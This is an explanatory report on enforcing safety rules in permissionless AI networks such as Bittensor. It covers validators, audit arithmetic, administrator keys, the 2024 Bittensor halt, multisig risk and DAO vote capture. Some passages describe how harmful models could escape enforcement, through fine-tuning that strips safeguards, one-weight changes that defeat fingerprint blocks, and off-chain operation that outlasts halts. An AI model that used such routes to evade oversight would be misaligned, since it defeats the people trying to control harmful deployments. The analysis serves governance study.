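# Who can enforce safety rules in permissionless AI training and inference networks

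## How permissionless AI networks work and what enforcing a rule takes

A permissionless AI network is a pool of computers, owned by many unrelated people, that together train an AI model or run one for customers. In principle, anyone can add a computer without an operator's approval. A blockchain usually handles payments and record-keeping. Supporters see these networks as an alternative to AI that a few companies build in their own data centers. Safety rules are harder to enforce in these networks. A company can switch off a dangerous model on machines it owns, but in a permissionless network different people may control the machines, money, software and model, and it is not obvious which of them could enforce a rule.

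In this report, a model is a long list of numbers called weights. To set the weights during training, a computer runs the model on a batch of text or images, measures how wrong its predictions were (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error (the gradient), makes those changes and repeats. In inference, a computer uses the finished weights to answer a request. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model, copy it or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of new examples. Training a large model takes many machines for weeks, but fine-tuning a small one may take a single machine an afternoon.

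### What the blockchain adds

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a blockchain to a bulletin board. Nobody can remove a message once it is posted, and a group of computers follows a common procedure to agree on the order of messages. Every reader sees the same finished record, so nobody can spend the same coin twice. Every valid message also gets onto the record eventually, even if some of the computers are hostile to the sender. This second guarantee, called censorship resistance, is the one that tends to obstruct safety enforcement. Some messages contain programs, called smart contracts, and every computer in the group applies their rules in the same way. Smart contracts can send payments automatically.

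Blockchains give strangers doing AI work a way to pay one another, a shared record, and software that runs without an operator. The AI work has to happen elsewhere because every computer that maintains a smart-contract chain repeats every calculation on it, as Allen and colleagues point out, and that is far too wasteful for a large neural network. On Bittensor, a blockchain that exists to pay for AI work, the work takes place off-chain, according to Bittensor's *The network*. The chain records who takes part, measures agreement about whose work is good, and pays in a token called TAO. A blockchain can therefore stop paying for a model, but it cannot stop a computer from running one.

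### Two kinds of validator

A good deal of confusion about who controls these networks comes from the word "validator", which covers two separate jobs.

A block validator orders transactions and adds blocks to the chain. On many chains, anyone can become one by locking up tokens as a stake, which the system confiscates for misbehavior it can check automatically (a penalty called slashing). Bittensor instead uses proof of authority, in which only an approved set of validators may write blocks, according to its *chain consensus* page. A block becomes final once validators with more than two-thirds of the voting weight agree. Outsiders can run a copy of the chain and check it, but they cannot add blocks. According to Bittensor's *questions and answers*, the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind the network, validates the blocks.

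Scoring validators check the output of nodes, the computers (and their operators) that supply AI work. They do not handle blocks. Bittensor, which calls these nodes miners, consists of subnets, each a separate market whose owner defines what counts as good work there. Scoring validators grade the miners, and a formula called Yuma Consensus combines the grades, giving more weight to validators with more stake. Of the tokens that go to a subnet, 41% reach the miners, 41% the validators and 18% the owner. *HadAgent* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival design, criticizes the consensus as "fundamentally subjective". For safety, this could be a strength, because a person can mark down a harmful model without first reducing "harmful" to something a program can test, whereas slashing needs a rule that the network can check.

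### One contribution to training

Suppose someone with a server full of graphics processors (GPUs) joins an open training run. The design described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it runs on a Bittensor subnet and every node works on a full copy of the model.

The newcomer registers on the chain to give its node an identity. The node obtains the current weights and downloads its assigned slice of the training data from online storage. The project's team chose and prepared this data. The node runs 30 training steps on its own, calculates how much the weights changed, and compresses that difference more than 146-fold. It then uploads the result to a storage bucket at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

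A scoring validator samples some of the uploads and measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying each one. It also compares how much each upload improves the loss on the node's assigned data and on random data. If the improvement is larger on random data, the node gets a negative score, since it probably copied someone else's work. The validator then picks up to 20 contributions for the round. Every node downloads these, averages them and applies the result, so all nodes hold the same new model. The chain pays nodes according to their scores, and the project publishes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, for anyone to use.

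Although the network is permissionless, several parties had a role in handling that contribution: the block validators, the subnet owner, the team that wrote the software and picked the data, Cloudflare, the scoring validator, the other nodes and whoever hosts the checkpoints. The team also adjusted training during the run. When fewer nodes turned up than the schedule required, it held the learning rate (the size of each training step) flat for 13,500 steps. Under the design, none of these parties checks what the model is learning to do beyond predicting text, so an update that taught it something dangerous would score well if it also lowered the loss.

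### One request for an answer

Inference involves a different set of participants. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a network called the Open Inference Market, which has an early live version named BeeNet, and describes each stage of a request from quote to payment.

A worker, the node in this design, posts a price and the models it can run. A gateway, which connects customers to the network, tests the worker with questions whose answers it already knows. The requester names a model, a deadline and a maximum price, and must agree that a stranger's machine may read the prompt. The gateway then signs a job envelope that includes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so neither side can change the deal afterwards. The worker runs the model and returns the answer, and both sign a receipt that goes into a public log. A public random number determines whether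 an auditor will rerun the job, but only after the receipt is logged. If nobody raises a dispute during a waiting period, a settler releases the money. One operator may hold several of these roles at first.

The waiting period does the policing. A worker's unpaid earnings serve as a deposit, and a worker caught cheating loses all of them. Let p be the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit catches a cheat, B any bond the worker posted, E its unpaid earnings and g what it gains by cheating on one job, say by running a smaller and cheaper model. Cheating does not pay if

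p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

A busy worker has more unpaid earnings at risk, so the network can audit a smaller share of its jobs. With a seven-day wait and a judge that catches 90% of audited cheats, Lin and Zhang calculate that about 0.32 reruns per worker per day are enough, however many jobs the worker handles.

Audits sometimes condemn honest workers, so more auditing also costs honest workers more income. The minimum audit rate that deters cheats and the maximum that honest workers will tolerate both fall in the same proportion as unpaid earnings grow. Waiting longer or growing the network therefore cannot make up for a judge that makes too many mistakes. If honest workers will tolerate losing 1% of their income, and the gain from cheating is at most the price of the job, the judge must wrongly condemn fewer than about 0.9% of the honest jobs it audits for any audit rate to both deter cheats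 and be acceptable to honest workers.

That requirement is demanding even when the judge only has to compare two runs of one model. These audits check only whether the worker ran the model the customer ordered, so a worker who runs a harmful model as ordered passes every audit. A network could in principle confiscate earnings for harmful outputs instead, but the same arithmetic would apply, and people disagree about harm far more often than 0.9% of the time.

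Some networks rely on other checks. Ritual, for example, uses either cryptographic proofs or trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use hardware isolation meant to stop a machine's owner from reading or altering what runs on it. *HadAgent* describes cryptographic proofs as prohibitively expensive for large models.

### Open at one layer, closed at another

A network can let anyone join and still be centrally controlled. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reserve "decentralised" for training on community machines with no central coordinating entity. They observed in mid-2025 that no training protocol fully met that definition. Many networks were already open to strangers in some respect.

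Agora, a training system from the company Pluralis Research, ran on contributors' hardware but depended on services that Pluralis controlled. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on home internet connections, trained a model over 40 days, with nodes joining and leaving throughout. Every node had to be admitted by the Authorizer, a single service run by Pluralis. The Authorizer can check a node's memory, connection speed and identity, and whether it runs an unmodified copy of the software. It then issues a signed, short-lived credential, and the other nodes refuse to communicate with any node that lacks one. Pluralis can expel a node "simply by declining to renew its credential". The company also kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines, and only its nodes could average the contributors' work. Avraham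 and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but they also write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", which means that Pluralis could have stopped it.

Other networks restrict different parts of the system. Bittensor lets anyone read and verify its blockchain, but only an approved set of block producers can add to it. Coordination software can be run by a company, as in Agora, or in a smart contract, as in Nous Research's Psyche network. Nous's *Democratizing AI* describes how Psyche keeps the list of participants and the state of each training run in a program on the Solana blockchain. Nous still planned to begin with a permissioned test network, and Lidin and colleagues class Psyche's first large run as whitelisted, meaning that only approved nodes could take part.

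The cost of hardware can limit who takes part in a permissionless network. The Covenant run was open to anyone, but it expected each participant to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which few individuals own. Marketplaces such as Akash, io.net and Render rent out GPUs and have no part in the training method. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) distinguishes them from incentive networks like Bittensor.

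Gateways range from services that vet every job to services that require no information from users. Venice.ai sells inference from open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a paper on software agents that outlive their owners. A company that doesn't identify its customers can still choose which models to offer them.

Weights are the layer where openness is hardest to reverse. Lidin and colleagues released their model's weights under a license that lets anyone use them. Agora instead splits the model into seven stages so that no contributor holds more than a fragment. However, Pluralis had its own nodes in every stage and saved the checkpoints to cloud storage, so it could presumably assemble the full model, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possesses it.

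### How large these networks are

The sector is small by the standards of leading AI companies. The table compares the main open-internet training runs with one conventional project. Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Machines | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 nodes (112 GPUs) | No |
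| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved nodes | No |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | at least 70 nodes in all, 16.9 per round on average | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributor nodes | Yes, through the Authorizer |
| Marin | 535 billion | 18 trillion | donated GPUs | No |

Marin is included for contrast. It is a public research project whose code, data and progress anyone can see, but it runs on GPUs that a foundation donated, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Only 23 billion of the model's 535 billion parameters are active at a time, so the gap in computing work per token is smaller than the total implies. On Covenant, about 24 nodes with eight GPUs each were submitting work at any step, for a total of just under 200 GPUs. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train its largest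 Llama 3 model, released in 2024.

Figures for money and users are less reliable. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million in venture capital. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026) reports, citing a company announcement, that one firm has $200 million staked on Bittensor. The amount staked reflects investors' interest but is weak evidence of use. Training runs publish their node counts, but reliable user counts for the inference networks are hard to find. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a report for the Decentralization Research Center, concludes from 36 interviews that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, and that working alternatives exist everywhere else.

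Rules are easier to enforce on a run with few operators. Someone who wanted to halt a run with 24 active nodes would have 24 operators to find, along with the few parties they all depend on.

### What enforcement takes

Making a safety rule stick takes five things:

1. a rule clear enough that people can tell when someone has broken it;
2. detection, meaning that somebody can see the breach;
3. a person or body entitled to decide what to do about it;
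4. the power to carry that decision out;
5. a result that lasts, so that the banned model is not back the next day under another name.

The middle three items resemble an account of accountability that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. It requires that conduct be observable, that the actor answer for it to a competent body, and that the body be able to impose consequences. Inside a company the third and fourth items usually go together, since the manager who decides to withdraw a model can order staff to withdraw it. In a network, different parties hold them. A court may have full authority to condemn a model but hold no keys to the network, and a node operator can delete the model from one machine but has no authority to decide for the others. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for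 the case where someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene.

Someone can download an image model with open weights and fine-tune it on a home computer to make sexual images of a real woman, using photographs of her without her consent. No network takes part in the fine-tuning, so no network could prevent it. The fine-tuning may well remove any safeguard that the original developer trained into the model. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. They can then offer the model on an inference network, where nodes load it and customers pay per image.

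Making a rule is easier than enforcing it. The rule could come from a statute, a gateway's terms of use, or a subnet owner who declares that prohibited models earn nothing.

Detecting images made without a person's consent is harder. The Open Inference Market's public log holds receipts but no prompts or images, so reading it would not reveal them. The node's owner can see what the machine produces, and so can a gateway that handles the answer unencrypted, but neither can tell from a picture alone whether the woman in it is a real person or whether she agreed. She can tell, but only if she finds out about the picture. If the network runs its models inside TEEs, the node's owner can't see the requests or the images either, barring an attack on the hardware. The protection that keeps customers' medical questions private also hides these requests. A gateway can block the model by its fingerprint,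 but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint.

Several parties could claim the right to decide. The gateway's operator can apply its own terms, and a subnet owner can rewrite the definition of good work. Token holders can vote if the network's rules allow it. A court can decide for everyone within its jurisdiction.

Several parties could act against an image model that breaks a safety rule. The gateway can remove the model from its list within minutes, which cuts off most customers. Scoring validators can give the model's hosts a score of zero, after which they still pay for electricity but earn nothing from the network. Block validators could try to refuse payments to the hosts, but the hosts would keep producing images for anyone who paid another way. On some chains, the holder of an administrator key, a cryptographic key that can change or halt the software without a vote, could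 stop everything at once, including payments for every harmless model on the network.

No participant in the network can enforce a rule permanently on its own. If the Open Inference Market quarantines a worker, the worker may return under a new identity for free, losing only its unpaid earnings. If one gateway removes a model, another may list it the same day. Even if every node deleted the model, the uploader and anyone else who had downloaded it would still have copies.

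## Administrator keys and emergency halts

A blockchain network's administrator key is the closest thing it has to a company's off switch. A cryptographic key is a long secret number that its holder uses to sign messages, and anyone can check a signature without learning the secret. An ordinary key controls the coins in one account, but the chain's software requires the administrator key's signature for certain commands that set the rules for every account.

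Many projects divide this power with a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of people sign, so that one thief or angry founder cannot act alone. Other projects give nobody the power. According to a report on blockchains by Trail of Bits, a security company, users have to trust either that unchangeable code was written without mistakes or that whoever can change the code will behave well, much as they would trust a company. Bittensor's users have to trust the people who can change its code.

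### How three signers change Bittensor

Bittensor calls its administrator account sudo, after the command that gives a user full control of a computer. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, sudo belongs to the Triumvirate, a multisig that requires signatures from two of three Opentensor Foundation keys. Bittensor's *Subtensor Pallets and Extrinsics* lists administrative commands for subnet settings, token issuance and the list of approved block producers.

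The most powerful command replaces the runtime, the program that processes every transaction. The chain keeps the runtime in its own records, so when it changes, every computer that follows the chain switches to the new rules. Bittensor's *Release process* gives the usual route:

1. A developer adds new code to the main copy of the software and raises its version number.
2. An automated system turns the code into a runnable file. Anyone can repeat this step and check that the result is identical.
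3. The system installs the file on a development network, runs some quick checks, and does the same on a test network after a person approves.
4. After another approval, the system uses its own key to propose the change on the main chain. That key is only half of a two-part account, so nothing happens yet.
5. Two Triumvirate members sign. Their approval supplies the other half, and the chain replaces its runtime.

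In August 2026, Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* announced an upgrade that was at its last step, "awaiting signatures". Each member had to run one command, which compared the proposal on the chain with the published one and then signed it. The notice also recommended rebuilding the file from source, but members could sign without doing so.

Urgent fixes take the same route, and Bittensor says that no side channel lets them skip the test networks. The automated system follows that rule, but the signers may not have to. They hold the sudo account, so two of them could presumably install a new runtime directly, and the release instructions cover runtimes deployed "outside the train", meaning without the automated system. The chain has no rollback, so if the signers install a bad runtime, they have to replace it with a newer one.

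One of the two ways to halt Bittensor's chain is through safe mode, a module in its runtime. According to Docs.rs' *pallet-safe-mode 15.0.0*, safe mode rejects every transaction that is not on a whitelist until the chain reaches a set block. A privileged account can switch it on, and an optional setting lets anyone do so by putting down a deposit.

The other way to halt the chain is to disconnect the computers that produce blocks, which their operators can do without an administrator key. Under Bittensor's two-thirds rule, block validators with one-third of the voting weight can stop transactions from becoming final by going offline.

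### Who holds the power now

Bittensor's signers used to face an additional check from a body called the Senate. According to older Bittensor documentation, an attacker had to compromise a Triumvirate member and control a majority of the Senate to pass a proposal. Bittensor has since removed the Senate from the runtime, and as of mid-2026 it had no on-chain voting.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on August 3, still carried a warning that the system meant to replace sudo was not on the main network. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), a preview of newer documentation, described the replacement as "live as of June 24th, 2026", but that page was last edited on June 19, before the stated launch. On June 11, the code was not final and had not reached even the development network, according to *Governance* (2026) from Taostats, a site that tracks Bittensor data.

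No later evidence suggests that the planned system, in which large stakeholders could cancel a change, launched. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* does not list it among the releases from July to the autumn, and in early December the release process still ended with the Triumvirate's signatures. Even under the planned system, the Triumvirate's three signers would have to approve a change first.

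The Foundation has also controlled the machines that produce blocks, and in July 2024 it was able to put them all behind a firewall. In February 2026, a roadmap from Bittensor (2026) still listed block production among the powers the Foundation had yet to give up. As of August 2026, according to Bittensor, changing the list of approved block validators required a privileged command, so the Triumvirate's signers could choose who produced blocks.

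The Foundation has said it wants to give this up, but the target date has moved. In spring 2026 it planned to spread the chain's computers across several organizations within six months, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. By August the target was "roughly the next year".

### The halt of July 2024

The best evidence of how fast this power works comes from a theft. On May 22, 2024, someone used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python packages. *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a company that works on Bittensor, found changes in only one file. Whenever a user unlocked a wallet, the altered file sent the wallet's keys to a web address that looked like the Foundation's.

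The attacker waited almost six weeks before using the keys. The table combines Manifold's timeline with the Foundation's account, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024).

| Time on July 2 (UTC) | What happened | Minutes since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 19:06 | The attacker starts draining wallets | 0 |
| 19:15 | Large validators lose funds | 9 |
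| 19:20 | The attacker starts sending TAO over a bridge to the Ethereum blockchain | 14 |
| 19:26 | The Foundation notices abnormal transfers | 20 |
| 19:27 | Outsiders warn Manifold | 21 |
| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge | 25 |
| 19:41 | The Foundation puts the block validators behind a firewall | 35 |

The Foundation took 20 minutes to notice the theft and another 15 to stop the chain. It called the result "safe mode", but according to The Block, a firewall kept other computers from connecting to the validators. The Foundation stopped the chain through its control of the machines, so a multisig would not have delayed the halt.

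Manifold closed the bridge first, four minutes after hearing about the attack. By then 3,000 TAO had crossed. The attacker sent another 10,000 TAO, which got stuck in the closed bridge. Closing this one service therefore trapped almost a third of the roughly 32,000 TAO ($8 million) stolen, without stopping other users' transactions on the chain. Manifold attributed its speed mostly to being in the "right place" at the "right time".

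The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024), published at 02:47 UTC on July 3, reported that the last block was produced about three hours earlier. That would be around 23:45 UTC, four hours after the Foundation's stated time. Most likely, somebody labeled US Eastern times as UTC, since 19:41 Eastern is 23:41 UTC. In that case, the intervals in the table are still correct. If the labels are right, the chain kept producing blocks for hours after the firewall went up, and the 35-minute figure for the halt is far too short.

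The halt lasted at least a day and a half, and two days after the theft the Foundation was still reviewing its code and users could not make transactions. Protos' *'Decentralized' AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack* acknowledged that stopping the chain may well have prevented further losses, but also reported the common objection that such powers contradict a network's claim to be decentralized. Recovering the money was left to investigators and courts. Fox Rothschild's *Bittensor Hackers, Accused of Stealing over $28 Million, Face Federal Lawsuit* describes the resulting US lawsuit, in which the accusations remain unproven.

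The 15 minutes it took to disconnect the machines would probably carry over to a safety incident, because disconnecting them takes the same time whatever the reason. The 20 minutes it took to detect the theft would not, because a theft appears on the public chain as a burst of transfers, whereas a model that starts giving people instructions for making a weapon leaves no trace there.

### What a halt leaves running

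Suppose a Bittensor subnet is serving a model that writes working malware for anyone who asks, and the Foundation halts the chain to stop it. During the halt, nobody can transfer or stake TAO, new nodes cannot register, and scoring validators cannot submit their grades. Miners also stop earning tokens, because the chain issues them block by block.

The miners' machines keep running when the chain halts because they work off the chain, and a gateway could pay the miners from its customers' card payments. An open training run could also continue for a while. In Covenant's design, nodes exchange updates through Cloudflare storage, so they could finish more rounds without a working chain as long as they were willing to work unpaid.

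The halt also stops payments on harmless subnets and obstructs people who are trying to protect themselves. In July 2024 the Foundation told users with stolen keys to create new wallets and move their funds once the chain resumed. The thief would still have the old keys then, so users would have to move their remaining funds before the thief did. ChainCatcher reported that the Foundation was working on a mechanism to protect the funds at risk.

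The signers could also act more narrowly, using a new runtime to end one subnet's payments without affecting the others. Bittensor has started to build switches for single functions. A September 2026 upgrade that lets certain validators trade baskets of subnet tokens includes a way to freeze that trading. In May 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, co-founder Jacob Steeves said that a group of approved proposers would eventually be able to vote to turn off payments to subnets that clearly abuse the system.

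That would be the most useful of these tools against a harmful model, although Steeves seems to have had economic cheating in mind. But it would only remove the miners' income from the network, so a miner who makes money from the malware itself would have no reason to stop.

### The Covenant dispute

Anyone who can cut off a subnet's income can use that power to punish its owner. Covenant AI, which trained Covenant-72B on a Bittensor subnet, accused Steeves of doing something close to this in April 2026. On April 9 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor and called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". The Block reported the accusations in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) and Steeves's reply the next day in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The last column of the table is an inference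 from how the chain works.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do that. He sold some of his tokens in three subnets that were not running | Chain records of sudo commands, token sales and payments |
| He removed the team's power to moderate its community channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts, but left Dare's moderator role in place | Discord's logs |
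| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure without consent | "Not even sure what this one means" | Chain records, if Dare meant a change to a subnet's settings |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Chain records for size and timing, if all his wallets are known |
| He controls the Triumvirate and makes changes alone | He did not address this | Chain records of who signed, but not of who influenced them |

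On payments, both men could be partly right. According to Bittensor, since December 2025 a subnet's share of new tokens had depended on how much TAO people were staking in it compared with how much they were taking out. A large holder could therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without using an administrator key. Steeves admitted selling and said his sales affected payments the same way anyone else's would. To Covenant, his selling during the argument may have looked much like cutting off its payments.

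Steeves also wrote that he had no "privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have". That is fair about selling tokens, but it does not address Dare's larger claim, because anyone with two Triumvirate signatures could rewrite the payment formula. The dispute is partly about whether Steeves can obtain those signatures.

The public chain should show whether a sudo command changed the payments to Covenant's subnets before April 9. If one did, the chain permanently records the command and the accounts that signed it. If none did, the first allegation rests only on token sales. The scoring validators' grades, also on the chain, would show whether Steeves was right that the subnets were idle and running on "near 100% burn code", which means that they destroyed nearly all the tokens meant for miners.

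The chain can record a sudo command that cuts off a subnet, but not the reason for it. The record looks the same whether the subnet was hosting malware or its owner had offended a founder. The signers would have to publish their reason, and somebody else would have to judge it.

Covenant responded the one way it could, by leaving. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and later traded at around $262. Large holders, presumably including Steeves, therefore have a reason not to drive successful projects away. But small holders who had no part in the dispute also lost money, and some users criticized Dare for leaving without warning the community.

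Selling can still reduce a subnet's income. According to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), an upgrade in July 2026 based payments on each subnet's average price over time, and a large sale lowers the price. The same release let others take over a subnet from its owner.

### When a court orders the signers to act

Signers sometimes use their keys because a court orders them to. In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. The thief later put part of the money into vaults, which are programs that hold collateral against a loan, and managed them through a service called Oasis. The signers of a multisig could change the programs that Oasis ran.

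On February 21, 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take the steps needed to retrieve the assets. The signers complied, and the assets went to a court-authorized third party. Oasis later said it had learned only on February 16, from a group of friendly hackers, that its administrator access made this possible. Issue 54 of the newsletter *Citation Needed* calls the episode a "counter-hack".

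This case is encouraging for anyone who wants enforceable rules. The court got a result within days, without finding the thief or obtaining the thief's keys, because it could act through an identifiable company whose signers would obey. A court could in principle order Bittensor's signers to stop paying a subnet in the same way, if it had jurisdiction over enough of them.

The case is less reassuring for users. Oasis said that it had kept the access only to protect customers' assets during an attack, and that its own team had not known the access could be used to move a customer's property. The customer in this case was a thief, but the signers could have carried out a worse order the same way. A government that wanted to suppress a lawful model would also start by looking for the signers.

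### Stolen keys and the number of signers

A thief who collects enough keys has the same power as the signers. In March 2022, attackers took more than $600 million from the Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators. The attackers got four keys from Sky Mavis, the company that made the game. They got the fifth signature through a permission that a related organization had given Sky Mavis and never revoked. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal.

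Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes an emergency response more likely to fail because somebody is asleep or on a plane. Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year, and any given signer has a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two of three keys is

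3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the chance of stealing one key. With p at 5%, this comes to about 0.7%. The same formula with p at 20% gives the chance that too few signers are available. The table does the calculation for other arrangements.

| Signatures needed | Thief gets enough keys in a year | Too few signers reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 48.8% |
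| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 5.8% |

On these numbers, a group of five that needs three signatures does better than Bittensor's arrangement on both counts. Adding signers helps, as long as they are separate people with separate security.

Keys are often not independent. Ronin's five-of-nine rule gave much less protection than it seemed to, because a break-in at one company supplied most of the signatures needed. Bittensor's three keys belong to one foundation, which appointed their holders. If a single breach could expose all three keys and had a 5% chance of happening in a year, the annual risk would be at least 5% however many signatures the chain required, rather than the 0.7% for independent keys. Shared employment also increases the risk of abuse and coercion, since one manager could pressure all three signers, or one court order to the foundation could reach them all.

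Concentrated control makes repairs quicker. On May 20, 2025, Bittensor's chain froze on its own, without an attack, at block 5,611,658. Shin's *The Bittensor Halt* asks whether centralization saved the network. One reader replied that a young network should accept central control because it lets the team fix major bugs fast, but added that moving away from central control gets harder as a network grows.

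Bittensor's plans would make emergency action slower. Under the proposed voting system, most privileged commands would wait at least 24 hours after the Triumvirate's approval unless three-quarters of the reviewers agreed to speed them up. The plans would also spread block production among independent organizations, so no single team could put every validator behind a firewall.

Steeves has said that the Foundation will then dissolve, and that its Canadian lawyers found this plan legally unusual. If it dissolves before the new system replaces sudo, three people could hold the keys with no organization behind them. A court that wanted to stop a model's payments would have to identify at least two of them and find out where they live.

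## Token voting, low turnout and capture

Many blockchain projects that want to take power away from a few key holders give it to everyone who holds their token. These groups are called decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. Members usually get one vote per token, and a smart contract carries out whatever they approve. It would be harder to pressure thousands of token holders into overturning a safety rule than three signers, but that protection depends on many people voting, and in most DAOs few do.

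### From proposal to execution

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, uses a typical procedure. Its token is COMP, and there are 10 million of them. As of mid-2024, a change took at least seven days:

1. Someone with at least 25,000 COMP of voting power, the proposal threshold, submits the exact program that will run if the vote passes.
2. Voters have two days to read it.
3. Voting stays open for three days. Holders vote themselves or delegate their voting power to a representative, called a delegate. The tokens stay with their owner either way.
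4. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against, and at least 400,000 votes for. This minimum is the quorum.
5. A timelock, a program that enforces a delay, holds the change for two more days. Then anyone can set it off.

The timelock is meant to catch mistakes and attacks, but Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that a delay alone does not stop an unsafe change. Someone has to notice the problem, and someone has to have the power to cancel the change.

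Token voting is slow in an emergency. In September 2021, Compound's token holders approved an upgrade with a bug that paid some users far too much COMP. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, told users that nobody could turn the payments off and that a fix had to go through the seven-day governance process. About $80 million in tokens was at risk at first, and more became claimable before the fix took effect. By contrast, Bittensor's Foundation says it needed 35 minutes to halt its chain in 2024. If a model on a network that had given up its emergency keys started giving people instructions for making a weapon, the network would have to wait for a vote, as Compound did.

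### Who votes

Votes and token balances on a public blockchain are easy to count, so researchers know a good deal about who decides. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) covers the complete voting history of 21 DAOs on Ethereum. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. Madhwal and colleagues started with all 7,864 organizations listed on Tally, a voting website, and narrowed them to 54 that had real proposals and a token with a market price.

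| Study | DAOs | Data from | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feichtinger and colleagues | 21 | January 2023 | In 17 DAOs, fewer than ten voters control a majority |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 | September 2025 | In 32 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders have registered less than half of the eligible tokens |
| Madhwal and colleagues | 54 | October 2026 | In the median DAO, people vote with 4.3% of all tokens, and the largest delegate has 42% of delegated votes |

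In the median DAO in the 2026 sample, two delegates together hold more than half of the delegated votes, and ten hold about 98%. These figures may understate the concentration, because one person can control several accounts and this would not be visible in the data. Pahari and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Fritsch and others, which found that in most DAOs three wallets held more than half of the votes cast.

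Low participation can let one delegate meet a quorum alone, or it can put the quorum out of reach. Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the delegates' votes in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, so a safety rule would need the support of only one or two people. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal, including a safety rule, could pass until more people took part.

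Delegation was supposed to help by letting busy holders pick a representative. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in most of the DAOs they studied, nearly all the voting power belonged to delegates who got more than half of their votes from a single holder, often themselves.

Some holders do not vote because they do not care, but the procedure also makes voting harder. In many DAOs, holders must register before voting and pay a transaction fee for each step. Holders have registered about 19% of the tokens in Compound and in Uniswap, a large token exchange, and about 4% in ENS, a naming service. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost 30% of the votes cast each day on ENS came from accounts with no voting power. They suspect that many of these voters did not know they had to register first by delegating their tokens to themselves. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public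 Tallies* (2024) describes research that found lower turnout when transaction fees were higher.

People who run a project often have a large say in its votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a research review, cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.54% of them, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide proposals alone. *Strategic Vote Timing* reports that insiders had decided at least one proposal in 20.4% of DAOs.

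Many of the DAOs in these samples run financial services, where a vote may move millions of dollars. People who ignore votes about their money seem unlikely to turn out for votes about content, though AI networks might attract more careful voters.

### What a majority costs

Suppose a DAO decides by simple majority, and everyone who normally votes opposes a proposal. Let S be the number of tokens, P the price of one, t the share of all tokens that opponents vote with, and q the quorum as a share of all tokens. An attacker voting alone needs slightly more than the larger of t and q, so the tokens cost about

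max(t, q) × S × P

If the rules require a two-thirds majority, the attacker needs twice as many votes as the opponents, so 2t replaces t. The table shows what the attack would cost in a hypothetical network with a 4% quorum and tokens worth $500 million in total.

| Tokens voting against | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (the median turnout) | $21.5 million | $43 million |
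| 13% | $65 million | $130 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $300 million |

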